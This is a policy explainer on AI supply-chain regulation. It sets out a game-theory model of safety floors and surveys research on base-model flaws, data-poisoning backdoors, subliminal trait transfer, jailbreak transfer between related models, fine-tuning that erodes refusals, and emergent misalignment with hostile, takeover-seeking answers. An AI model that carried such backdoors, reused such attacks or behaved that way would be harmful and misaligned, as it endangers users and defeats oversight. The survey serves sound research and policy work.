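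Regulating applications also has practical advantages. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note that agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration already have staff, test methods and legal powers for products in their sectors. Such an agency could set a maximum error rate for medical software and check real-world results against it. Rules become less targeted the further up the supply chain they apply.

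The disadvantage of regulating only applications is that somebody has to watch every use. A regulator may have to oversee thousands of firms, many without the staff to comply well. A health chatbot that also answers insurance questions could fall under two agencies with conflicting rules, and a new kind of product could fall under none. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the likelihood of punishment deters people far more than its severity. This is an argument for regulating the developers of base models, because there are few enough of them to inspect.

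### Giving customers the model itself

Rules on applications can also make the note-taker company responsible for faults it can't see or correct. To fix this, *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) proposed leaving the legal duties with downstream companies but requiring any upstream developer that sells a model for high-risk uses, such as medicine or hiring, to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training.

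Most customers reach a model through an API, a connection for sending in text and receiving answers. An API limits how customers can examine or change the model, and because developers charge by the amount of data, thorough testing is expensive. If the note-taker company had the model on its own machines, it could test it inside the finished product as often as it liked, remove parts of it or retrain it. In Engler's view, the company could then bear full responsibility for the result, and the law would not need to define general-purpose AI.

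Whisper gives a rough idea of how much this would achieve. OpenAI had published Whisper's weights, so Nabla could do most of what Engler describes, but it still relied on clinicians' corrections to find errors. Having the model makes faults easier to find, but a small company may not know how to remove those that arose in pretraining.

The proposal also works against the security duties in base-model rules. If 500 companies each hold a copy of a model's weights, a thief could steal them from any of the 500. Engler admits that his plan does nothing about what he calls "proliferation harms", such as deepfake pornography and disinformation, and probably makes them slightly worse. He thinks no rule on models can prevent those harms and would leave them to other measures, such as content moderation. That position is harder to accept now than it was in 2022, because the strongest models can find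 security flaws in widely used software.

So most of these critics leave something for the upstream developer to do, whether refusing certain requests, testing advanced models or handing over the weights. A stricter version of their view would regulate only applications and leave everything upstream to the market. Judging that version requires considering how upstream developers would react.

### A game between two companies

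Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari studied that reaction in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2026. They used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. Their game has two players, a "generalist" *G* (the upstream developer) and a "domain specialist" *D* (the downstream developer). A regulator sets the rules before they start.

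The simplest version has only one quantity, safety, and proceeds in four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the base model, for the application, for both or for neither.
2. The upstream developer brings the base model to a safety level β0, or withdraws.
3. The downstream developer sees that level and raises it to β1, the safety of the finished product, or withdraws.
4. The product earns revenue, which the two companies share. If either has withdrawn, both get nothing.

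Each company wants the largest profit, which the model calls utility. For the upstream developer, that is its share of the revenue minus what it spent on safety:

$$U_G = \delta r \beta_1 - c_0 \beta_0^2$$

The downstream developer keeps the rest of the revenue and pays for the safety that it adds to the model:

$$U_D = r \beta_1 (1-\delta) - c_1 (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

Here *r* is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and *δ* is the upstream developer's share of that revenue. The costs *c0* and *c1* describe how expensive safety is for each company. Because the formulas square the amount of work, each further improvement costs more than the one before. Both companies earn more from a safer product, but each pays only for its own part of the work.

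### A worked example

In an example where *c0*, *c1* and *r* are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, *δ* is 0.5. Solving the game starts with the last move, which is the downstream developer's. An extra unit of safety earns this developer 0.5 and costs it twice the amount it has already added, so it stops after adding 0.25. It adds the same amount whatever the quality of the model it receives.

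The upstream developer can predict this. Each unit of safety it builds into the model will raise the finished product's safety by a full unit, and it will receive half of the extra revenue. By the same arithmetic, it also stops at 0.25. Without regulation, then, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50, half from each company, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose that the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the application, just below the 0.50 it already reaches, and nothing from the base model. The downstream developer must now reach 0.49 even if the base model is poor. If the upstream developer does no safety work, the downstream developer still makes a tiny profit of about 0.005 by doing it all itself, so it stays in business. The upstream developer then receives half the revenue from a product at 0.49, which is 0.245, and has no costs. This is more than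 the 0.1875 it made before, so it stops investing. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, which leaves patients slightly worse off.

The loss can be larger. The upstream developer saves 0.0625 by cutting its safety work to zero, and loses half of the resulting drop in the product's safety, so it gains from the cut as long as safety falls by less than 0.125. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, but one just above 0.375 lowers the product's safety to that level, a quarter below what it would have been with no law.

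The table compares this rule with others in the same game.

| Minimum safety level | Upstream contribution | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the application | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 for the application | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the base model | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the base model, 1.0 for the application | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

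A safety floor of 0.5 on the base model alone raises the product's safety to 0.75, because the downstream developer still adds its usual 0.25. The upstream developer pays for the improvement, and its profit falls by a third. If the floor exceeds about 0.68, the upstream developer loses money and withdraws, so a rule on base models alone cannot raise the product's safety much above 0.93.

With floors of 0.5 on the base model and 1.0 on the application, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. A voluntary agreement to meet the same levels would fail because the downstream developer moves last. Once the base model has reached 0.5, the downstream developer can break the agreement and add only 0.25, which raises its own profit from 0.25 to about 0.31 and cuts the upstream developer's to 0.125. The upstream developer foresees this and does not make the investment.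 A binding rule prevents the breach, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

The row with a floor of 1.0 on the application alone matters most here. Laufer and colleagues do not single it out, but it follows from their formulas. A strict rule on applications reaches the same safety level as the pair of rules. The upstream developer does a little more than it would without regulation, because with a worse model its customer would lose money and give up. In this game, then, weak rules on applications can fail, while strict ones can work but leave the downstream developer with no profit. Its profit in this case is exactly zero, so any cost that the formula leaves out, such as rent, would drive it from the market. Regulating both companies gives the same safety at a lower total cost, because they share the work more evenly.

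### How general the result is

The example illustrates a general result. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in every one-quantity game with costs of this form, some floor on the application alone lowers safety, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue. Such a floor must be weak, meaning below the level the product would have reached without regulation. A floor at or above that level cannot reduce safety below the unregulated outcome. They also prove that a pair of floors slightly above the unregulated levels can always make both companies better off.

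In a revised version from June 2025, Laufer and colleagues let the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Weak rules on applications still reduce safety whenever both companies would invest in both without regulation. In one example, they tested more than 100,000 combinations of minimum safety levels and found some that lowered safety and others that benefited both companies. Safety can fall even when the law covers both companies, if the minimum for the base model is very low, but it never falls when the law covers only the base model's developer.

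Negotiation does not remove the problem either. Suppose that, after hearing about the 0.49 floor, the companies agree on a new revenue split that maximises their combined profit. The upstream developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and contributes 0.245, almost as much as before, and the final safety level is still 0.49. The upstream developer's large withdrawal in the worked example therefore depends on a fixed split, but the small loss of safety does not.

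Laufer and colleagues leave most questions about several competing products to later work, but their formula for the upstream developer's profit adds up its revenue from every product, so the example can be extended to a base model that serves both a note-taker and a homework helper. Without regulation, the developer would bring the model to 0.5, because it now earns from both products, and each product would reach 0.75. If the regulator sets a floor of 0.74 for the note-taker only, the developer maximizes its profit by bringing the model only to 0.25. The note-taker then reaches 0.74, but the unregulated homework helper falls to 0.50. A law that covers only high-risk uses could therefore reduce safety most in products that it does not cover.

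### What the game takes for granted

The game is theoretical, and nobody has yet observed an upstream developer cutting its safety work in response to a rule on applications. Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026) that the model does not measure any existing law. The model's usefulness to a lawmaker depends on how well its assumptions match real conditions.

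The model assumes that customers pay for safety. A safer product always earns more, so both companies invest in safety before any regulator appears. A hospital may well pay more for accurate notes if it can tell which notes are accurate, but it will not pay for safety that it cannot observe or that protects only strangers. If the market does not reward safety at all, unregulated companies invest nothing in it, and a minimum standard cannot reduce that investment further. The revised paper accepts this. The finding that a weak rule can backfire therefore applies mainly to harms that the market already restrains to some degree. For harms that the market ignores, which are often the ones that most need a law, even a weak rule on applications would be an improvement in this model.

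The game also represents safety as a single number, so one company's work can replace the other's. In practice, the two companies do different work. An upstream developer can change the training data, while a note-taker company can add a filter for drug names that do not exist. That filter may catch "hyperactivated antibiotics" but miss an invented symptom. If the downstream company cannot make up for a poor model, an upstream developer that stopped working on the model would cause its customer to fail the legal standard, and the product would disappear. A strict rule on applications would then push the upstream developer to do more.

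Rules on applications alone would be more likely to be enough if the companies building applications could choose between base models. Laufer compares such rules with a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient and asks nothing of large suppliers, who could then relax their own checks. But a restaurant that keeps finding bad fish will change its supplier. The downstream company in Laufer's game cannot switch, because there is only one upstream developer. In the real market there are several strong models to choose from, but not many, and a company that has fine-tuned and tested its product on one of them cannot switch quickly. Curl and Rozenshtein discuss a related principle from accident law, which gives responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, but they concede that people will often disagree about who that is. Laufer thinks it is a mistake to look for a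 single best-placed company, because a rule for one company changes what the other does.

The case for upstream rules depends most on the assumption that downstream work can add safety but never remove it. In the game, β1 cannot be lower than β0, so all the safety that the upstream developer builds in reaches the patient. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's safeguards, especially in open-weights models. If only half of the upstream developer's work survived, a floor of 0.5 on the base model would give a product at 0.50 instead of 0.75. If none of it survived, the floor would cost the developer money and do nothing for the patient. Because the game assumes that the base model's safety carries over to the product, its results are not evidence that this happens.

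It also takes enforcement as given. Both companies obey every floor, because the penalties are severe and the regulator can apparently measure the product's safety directly. A real regulator would find the floor on the base model harder to check than the floor on the application. It could compare a sample of the note-taker's output with recordings of the consultations, but it has no comparable test for a model with countless uses. If it could enforce only the floor on the application, the upstream developer would ignore its own floor, and the outcome would shift from the best row of the table to the one in which the downstream developer earns nothing.

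The EU's staggered timetable avoids the specific trap in the game because the upstream duties became enforceable first. But for most base models, those duties are to document and disclose, which a developer can do without making its model safer, so they are not a floor in the game's sense. Only the duties to reduce the risks of systemic-risk models and secure those models come close to such a floor, and they concern large-scale harms more than the accuracy of a doctor's notes. If the forthcoming rules for high-risk products turn out to be weak, developers of ordinary base models would have much the same incentive as the upstream developer in the game to leave safety work to their customers.

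## Do a base model's flaws reach the products built on it?

In Laufer and colleagues' game, all the safety that the upstream developer builds into a model reaches the customer. The argument for upstream rules also depends on the model's flaws reaching the customer.

Whether a base model's flaws reach an application depends partly on how the developer builds it. The cheapest way is prompting, in which the developer writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and sends them to the model with every request. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. Light fine-tuning usually freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, most often with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Heavy fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, sometimes in several stages. Bias tends to survive prompting best and heavy fine-tuning worst, but some deliberately planted flaws survive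 heavy fine-tuning too.

Some traits of a base model hardly change whichever method the developer picks. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), fine-tuning mostly teaches a model the format of its answers, and using it to add new facts makes the model fabricate more. A note-taker company whose base model knows too few drug names therefore can't safely assume that fine-tuning will supply the missing ones.

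### Bias in fine-tuned classifiers

An early and influential study found evidence against the idea that products inherit a base model's flaws. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The first task used more than 400,000 biographies and 28 occupations, and the second used just under 130,000 comments. Earlier classifiers had treated groups unequally on both tasks. For example, they recognised surgeons less often when the biography said "she", so an employer using such a tool to search for candidates would overlook some women.

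Before fine-tuning, the researchers altered the base model. In some versions they reduced its bias with a mathematical correction to how it represents words. In others they added random noise, or skipped pretraining and started from random weights. These changes mostly did not alter the bias of the finished classifiers, although they should have if products inherit a base model's bias. However strong the correction, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Even the version with no pretraining was biased in nearly the same way across occupations (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match), although it was less accurate overall.

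Most of the bias came from the fine-tuning data. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's recognition of women relative to men was 6.5% higher. Cutting the base model's bias by as much as the correction had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in this relative recognition. The base model mattered more in the toxicity task, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

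A simple correction failed downstream as well as upstream. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data, the bias of the pretrained model barely changed. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had reported better results from a different upstream method, which gave the base model an extra round of fine-tuning designed to reduce bias. Part of the improvement lasted through later fine-tuning for other tasks.

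### Bias in models that follow instructions

Many applications now use a generative model without fine-tuning it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested this case on four models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Their main test used 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to decide which worker the pronoun referred to. The researchers measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male, first from its raw predictions and then with prompts.

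Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. In a question-answering test, the correlation was almost perfect for age but only moderate for nationality and sexual orientation.

A high correlation means that the same jobs stay stereotyped in the same direction, but the amount of bias can still change. Prompting reduced the average bias of Llama 3 70B from 22% to about 10%, and that of the smaller Llama 3 8B from 37% to 28%.

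A downstream developer may find instructions that remove the remaining bias, but it has to test them on the model it uses. One technique brought the smaller Llama model below 6%, but it hardly weakened the link between original and prompted bias in two other models, Mistral and Falcon. Methods that have a model check its own answers for stereotypes made the smaller Llama slightly worse.

A base model's flaws therefore seem to carry over more strongly under prompting than they did in Steed and colleagues' classifiers, which makes sense because prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different kinds of model, different tasks and different measures. Sivakumar and colleagues also note that their correlations don't prove causation.

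Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, came closer to showing cause by swapping fine-tuning data between models. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on both their own and each other's data, then scored every version on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". Versions with the same pretrained model had more similar biases than versions with the same fine-tuning data. These experiments used LoRA in a form chosen to approximate full fine-tuning. Results from fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral supported the finding.

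Fine-tuning still changed how strong the biases were. One test measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, whether a model accepts an argument because its conclusion is believable. The pretrained versions of T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored -0.32. An evaluator who tested only the pretrained models would have found almost no bias on this test.

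Stereotypes seem to form very early in training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 snapshots of models at different points in their training. In one model with a billion weights, stereotyping rose fastest during the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed roughly level through every later stage, including heavy fine-tuning. The training data only partly determined the result. Ten models trained on the same data with different random seeds had similar bias overall, but their scores for bias about physical appearance differed by up to 19 percentage points. When the training data left out Reddit, gender bias fell on both of the study's tests, but racial bias rose on one and fell on the other. A description of the training data is therefore not enough to predict a model's biases reliably, and they have to be measured in the model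 itself.

If bias forms in pretraining, correcting it upstream could help many products at once. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) gives this some support. A correction learned on the pretrained versions of Llama and Mistral also greatly reduced stereotyping in the versions their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The paper concludes that models would not need to be corrected separately. That goes further than the experiment, which used general-purpose models rather than, say, a hiring tool fine-tuned on one employer's past decisions. Steed and colleagues' results with classifiers suggest that such a tool would still learn the employer's bias from those decisions.

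Other flaws hardly appear until fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied models that drop a correct answer because of a cue in the prompt, such as an answer the user suggests. In one model, the first round of fine-tuning raised the rate of this from 5.3% to 57.7%. The upstream developer normally does that round before release, so customers still receive the flaw with the model, but rules that covered only pretraining data would miss it.

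### Poisoned training data

Bias usually enters a model by accident, but an attacker can also deliberately plant material in the training data so that the model learns a hidden or harmful behaviour. This is called data poisoning. The behaviour is often a backdoor, meaning that it appears only when the input contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computers, because developers gather much of their pretraining data from the web, where anyone can publish.

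Three studies have pretrained models from scratch on deliberately poisoned data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the effects outlast the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned samples an attacker needs. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned its poisoned models into agents that run commands on a computer.

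| Study | Model size (weights) | Poison | Result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 600 million to 7 billion | 0.1% of the data | Three of four behaviours survived chatbot fine-tuning | Pretraining at full length |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents | The trigger made every model produce gibberish | Survival through realistic fine-tuning |
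| Hu and colleagues | 600 million to 4 billion | 0.1% of the data | A harmful command survived all later training | Commercial-scale models, and commands that adapt to the situation |

Zhang and colleagues poisoned training data to make their models produce gibberish, reveal their confidential instructions, comply with dangerous requests, and favour certain products or false facts. Safety training removed the compliance with dangerous requests, but the other three behaviours persisted. The gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The planted preferences needed no trigger, so they could affect anyone who asked about the topic. The experiment used ordinary products and facts, but the same flaw could lead a medical application to favour one company's drug.

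Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, so huge datasets did not dilute the poison as had commonly been assumed. An attack with 250 documents worked even on the largest model, where they made up 0.00016% of the training text, but an attack with 100 failed. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour measured straight after pretraining and should not be read as the number needed to corrupt a finished product. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

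Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour over a longer series of training stages. With one kind of trigger, the smallest model issued the planted command on 13% of test prompts, the middle one on 52% and the largest on 93%. With another kind, the largest model issued it on about 10%. These figures count a prompt if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, which favours the attacker, though an agent in real use would give an attacker many attempts. When the researchers cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 and used the weaker trigger, the largest model still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, but they ran that test only once.

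Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command. Such a model would probably pass a safety evaluation unless the tester included the trigger.

The later training in these experiments used clean data and went well beyond what a small note-taker company would do, so such a company shouldn't expect its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. If it only writes prompts, it doesn't change the weights, which contain the backdoor.

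### Securing and tracing the data

The security duties in base-model rules do little about a web page that someone poisoned before the developer copied it. To address this, the rules would have to cover how the developer chooses and screens its sources and controls changes to the data before training.

Screening can miss poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues expect some of their poison to get past most filters because it is ordinary English, and nobody can read a whole pretraining dataset. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, because very little is needed. The sample checks that China requires would almost certainly miss such a small amount.

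Suppose a researcher finds a poisoned website. A developer that has kept copies of its training data, and a record of which documents went into which model, can trace which models learned from that site and warn the companies that use them. A public list of scraped domains is much less useful for this, because it doesn't show what the pages contained when the developer collected them. Stored copies and records don't prevent poisoning by themselves, and they help only if somebody finds the poisoned data.

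Zhang and colleagues also suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large models, at different rates, and measure which ones survive to release. This would fill the most obvious gap in the evidence, because all three studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A regulator could reasonably ask developers for the results.

Duties on base-model developers would still leave part of the problem to the companies that build applications. When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of bad examples, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. A note-taker company that fine-tunes on recordings from many clinics therefore needs to protect its own data from poisoning. Because nobody can guarantee clean pretraining data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's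 actions before they run, limit its permissions and ask a person to approve risky commands. The company that builds the agent usually controls those measures.

### Traits passed through generated data

Developers also train models on text that other models have written. A 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a trait can pass from one model to another this way even when the text appears to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

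1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on what remains.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it has become more likely to name cats.

Somebody who inspected the training data would have seen only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Their mathematical explanation is that when two models begin with the same weights, training the student on the teacher's output pushes the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this condition, reporting no transfer in either direction between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen.

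Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer is much stronger when teacher and student share a base model, but can happen without one. They compared many pairs of small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students picked up the preference more strongly than any untreated model, and in half of those cases it became at least 35 percentage points more likely. When teacher and student came from two different model families, 14% of students did so, and the typical increase was 2.5 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also pass between different models when the training data covers a wide range of topics.

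It is less clear how often this would matter in a product. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, and that it depended mostly on giving the student the same standing instructions in use as in training. In one case, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers with matching instructions and in 13% with none, compared with 9% before training. A company that writes its own instructions might therefore suppress an inherited trait without knowing it was there. But Tang and colleagues found that transfer did occur under full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, so full fine-tuning is not a dependable protection.

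A fondness for wolves is harmless, but the phenomenon concerns regulators because researchers have passed backdoors between models in the same way, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes. Content filters are a poor defence when the content looks innocent. Developers would do better to record which model generated each dataset, so that a company can check whether its own model came from the same base model. This matters most for cheap distillation, in which a small developer may train on the output of a larger model's close relative.

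### Weaknesses that related models share

Models with a common ancestor also tend to fail on the same attacks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. They ran pretraining three separate times on each of 25 datasets. They then safety-trained two copies of each resulting model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models with a billion weights each. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

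| What two models have in common | Correlation between the prompts that break them |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

The choice of data explained about half of the variation in how often models failed, but it had little influence on which prompts broke them, which depended far more on the particular pretraining run. An attacker can exploit this by finding the most effective attack template on one model and reusing it on another from the same run. Of 91 templates, the most effective on one model was also the most effective on the other 67% of the time when both came from the same run, but only 27% of the time when they came from separate runs with the same data.

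These numbers are evidence for the single point of failure that Bommasani and colleagues warned about, but they probably overstate the risk for real products. The most closely related models in the experiment differed only in the order of their safety examples, whereas two companies that build on one base model will use different data, instructions and filters. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence from more varied models, in which attacks tuned on a pretrained model worked better against models fine-tuned from it than attacks tuned on unrelated models did. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on a published base model before trying them on the products built on it.

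Defenders could use the same family links. If a tester finds a weakness in one product, every company using the same base model should hear about it, but somebody has to know which companies those are. Model-sharing platforms let developers name the base model they used, but naming it is optional and nobody verifies it. Chang and colleagues' results suggest a partial check, because a model's failures identify its pretraining run. A random set of 50 jailbreak prompts was enough to pick the right run out of 75 in 98% of cases. That test used small models, a known list of candidates and no product filters, so identifying the model inside a commercial application would be harder.

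## Do a base model's safeguards survive in the products built on it?

A base model's safeguards often carry over to the products built on it less reliably than its flaws do, which makes rules for base models less valuable. A company that fine-tunes a model can weaken its safeguards without meaning to. How much protection remains depends on the kind of safeguard and on who holds the weights.

### Where the safeguards are

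Developers of base models mainly rely on three kinds of safeguard:

- **Trained refusals.** The developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change it.
- **Filters around a hosted model.** Separate software on the developer's servers screens what users send and what the model returns. A customer who reaches the model through an API can't switch this software off, but someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it.
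- **Missing knowledge.** The developer removes dangerous material from the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. To undo this, someone has to teach the model what is missing.

A note-taking company that only writes prompts for a hosted model keeps all of the model's safeguards. If it fine-tunes the model through the developer's own service, the filters stay in place but the refusals may weaken. If it downloads the weights, it has no filters unless it builds some. Even a product built on an unmodified model is not fully protected, because users can get past both refusals and filters with jailbreaks, as Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

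### Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

In the best-known study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on harmless public collections of instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. After one pass through one of these collections, Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Deliberately fine-tuning the models on a very small set of harmful examples raised it much further, to about 90% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama 2.

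The usual goal of fine-tuning helps to explain the accidental loss. Training looks for the change in the weights, *Δθ*, that makes a set of *m* example answers as likely as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here *θ* is the original weights, *s_i* the standing instructions, *u_i* the user's message and *a_i* the answer the company wants. If the examples contain no harmful requests, nothing in the formula penalises a change that weakens refusals. Adding examples of refusals to the data helps only partly. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cut the share of worst-graded replies from 31.8% to about 20%, still far above the original model's 5.5%.

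Newer models have the same problem. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on up to five kinds of harmless data. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data, the model refused fewer harmful requests afterwards. The table gives the results for the two Llama models, which refused about 80% and 78% of harmful requests before fine-tuning.

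| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B, change in refusals (percentage points) | Llama 3.2 3B, change in refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −2.8 | −5.6 |
| Medicine | −23.8 | −15.7 |
| Law | −28.4 | −35.9 |
| Computer code | −29.2 | −64.5 |
| General instructions | −39.9 | −44.2 |

The type of data used in fine-tuning is a poor predictor of how much a model's safeguards will weaken. The smaller Llama model lost 64.5 points after fine-tuning on code, while a Qwen model of similar size lost only 0.3 after fine-tuning on the same code. A developer therefore can't tell customers in advance how much their fine-tuning will weaken the safeguards, and each customer has to measure it.

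In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues turned the smaller Llama model into a clinical assistant by training it on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions hardly changed, but its refusal rate on one standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A repair that blends some of the original weights back in took less than five seconds and raised the rate to 72.0% without reducing the exam score. Another repair, applied too strongly, lowered the refusal rate further, to 13.5%.

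A second case study concerned a tool that advises on loans. After fine-tuning on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell by only four points, a drop a company might well accept. But the share of its answers that cited a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, rose from 67% to 96%. A general safety test would have missed most of this, whether run on the base model or the finished product.

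These experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion weights and one standard fine-tuning method, and the researchers' company makes the repair software. Fine-tuning did not always reduce safety in other medical models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety improved in one family, UltraMedical, and worsened in three others.

How much a weaker refusal matters also depends on the product. Doctors are unlikely to ask a note-taker how to make illegal drugs, but members of the public may well ask a health chatbot. Bias in the loan tool is a fault in its main task. The company that fine-tuned each model has the altered version and knows its purpose, so it is usually better placed than the upstream developer to find and repair weakened safeguards.

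### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that never appear in the new data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on code with security holes. Some of the models then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including wishes to harm people or take over the world. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

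Later tests suggest that the effect is real but far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that GPT-4o misbehaved in 20% of its answers to eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. They also wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code completed that sentence by threatening the person with a gun, while a version trained on secure code completed it by ending the friendship.

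They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Only two of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs, and those two had more than 200 billion weights. Three more showed it in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports worse behaviour after insecure-code training in all four models it tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights. None of these experiments covers the leading closed models of late 2026. Since the effect was most consistent in large models, a company that fine-tunes one of the newest models should not assume the model is immune.

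A careful company can often avoid the problem. Models usually learned the task before they began to misbehave, and in five of the seven runs where misbehaviour appeared, stopping training early prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. In similar experiments with medical data, early stopping prevented a spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases. To choose when to stop, a company must compare versions of the model saved at different stages of training. Schreiber and Goldstein could not get such versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts, so they slowed the training instead and removed about three-quarters of the misbehaviour. An upstream developer that sells fine-tuning could make early stopping easier by giving customers the intermediate versions.

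Ordinary tests may miss misalignment that remains in a model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed normal in standard tests whatever the mixture, but gave more misaligned answers when its standing instructions concerned coding. This happened more often when the data contained more insecure code. GPT-4.1 also behaved worse when it received coding instructions. A company therefore needs to test its product with the instructions and kinds of requests it will receive in use, because the base model's developer does not know them.

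### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are fragile partly because the model still has the knowledge needed to answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They tested for this knowledge with related but fairly harmless exam questions.

The filter had two stages:

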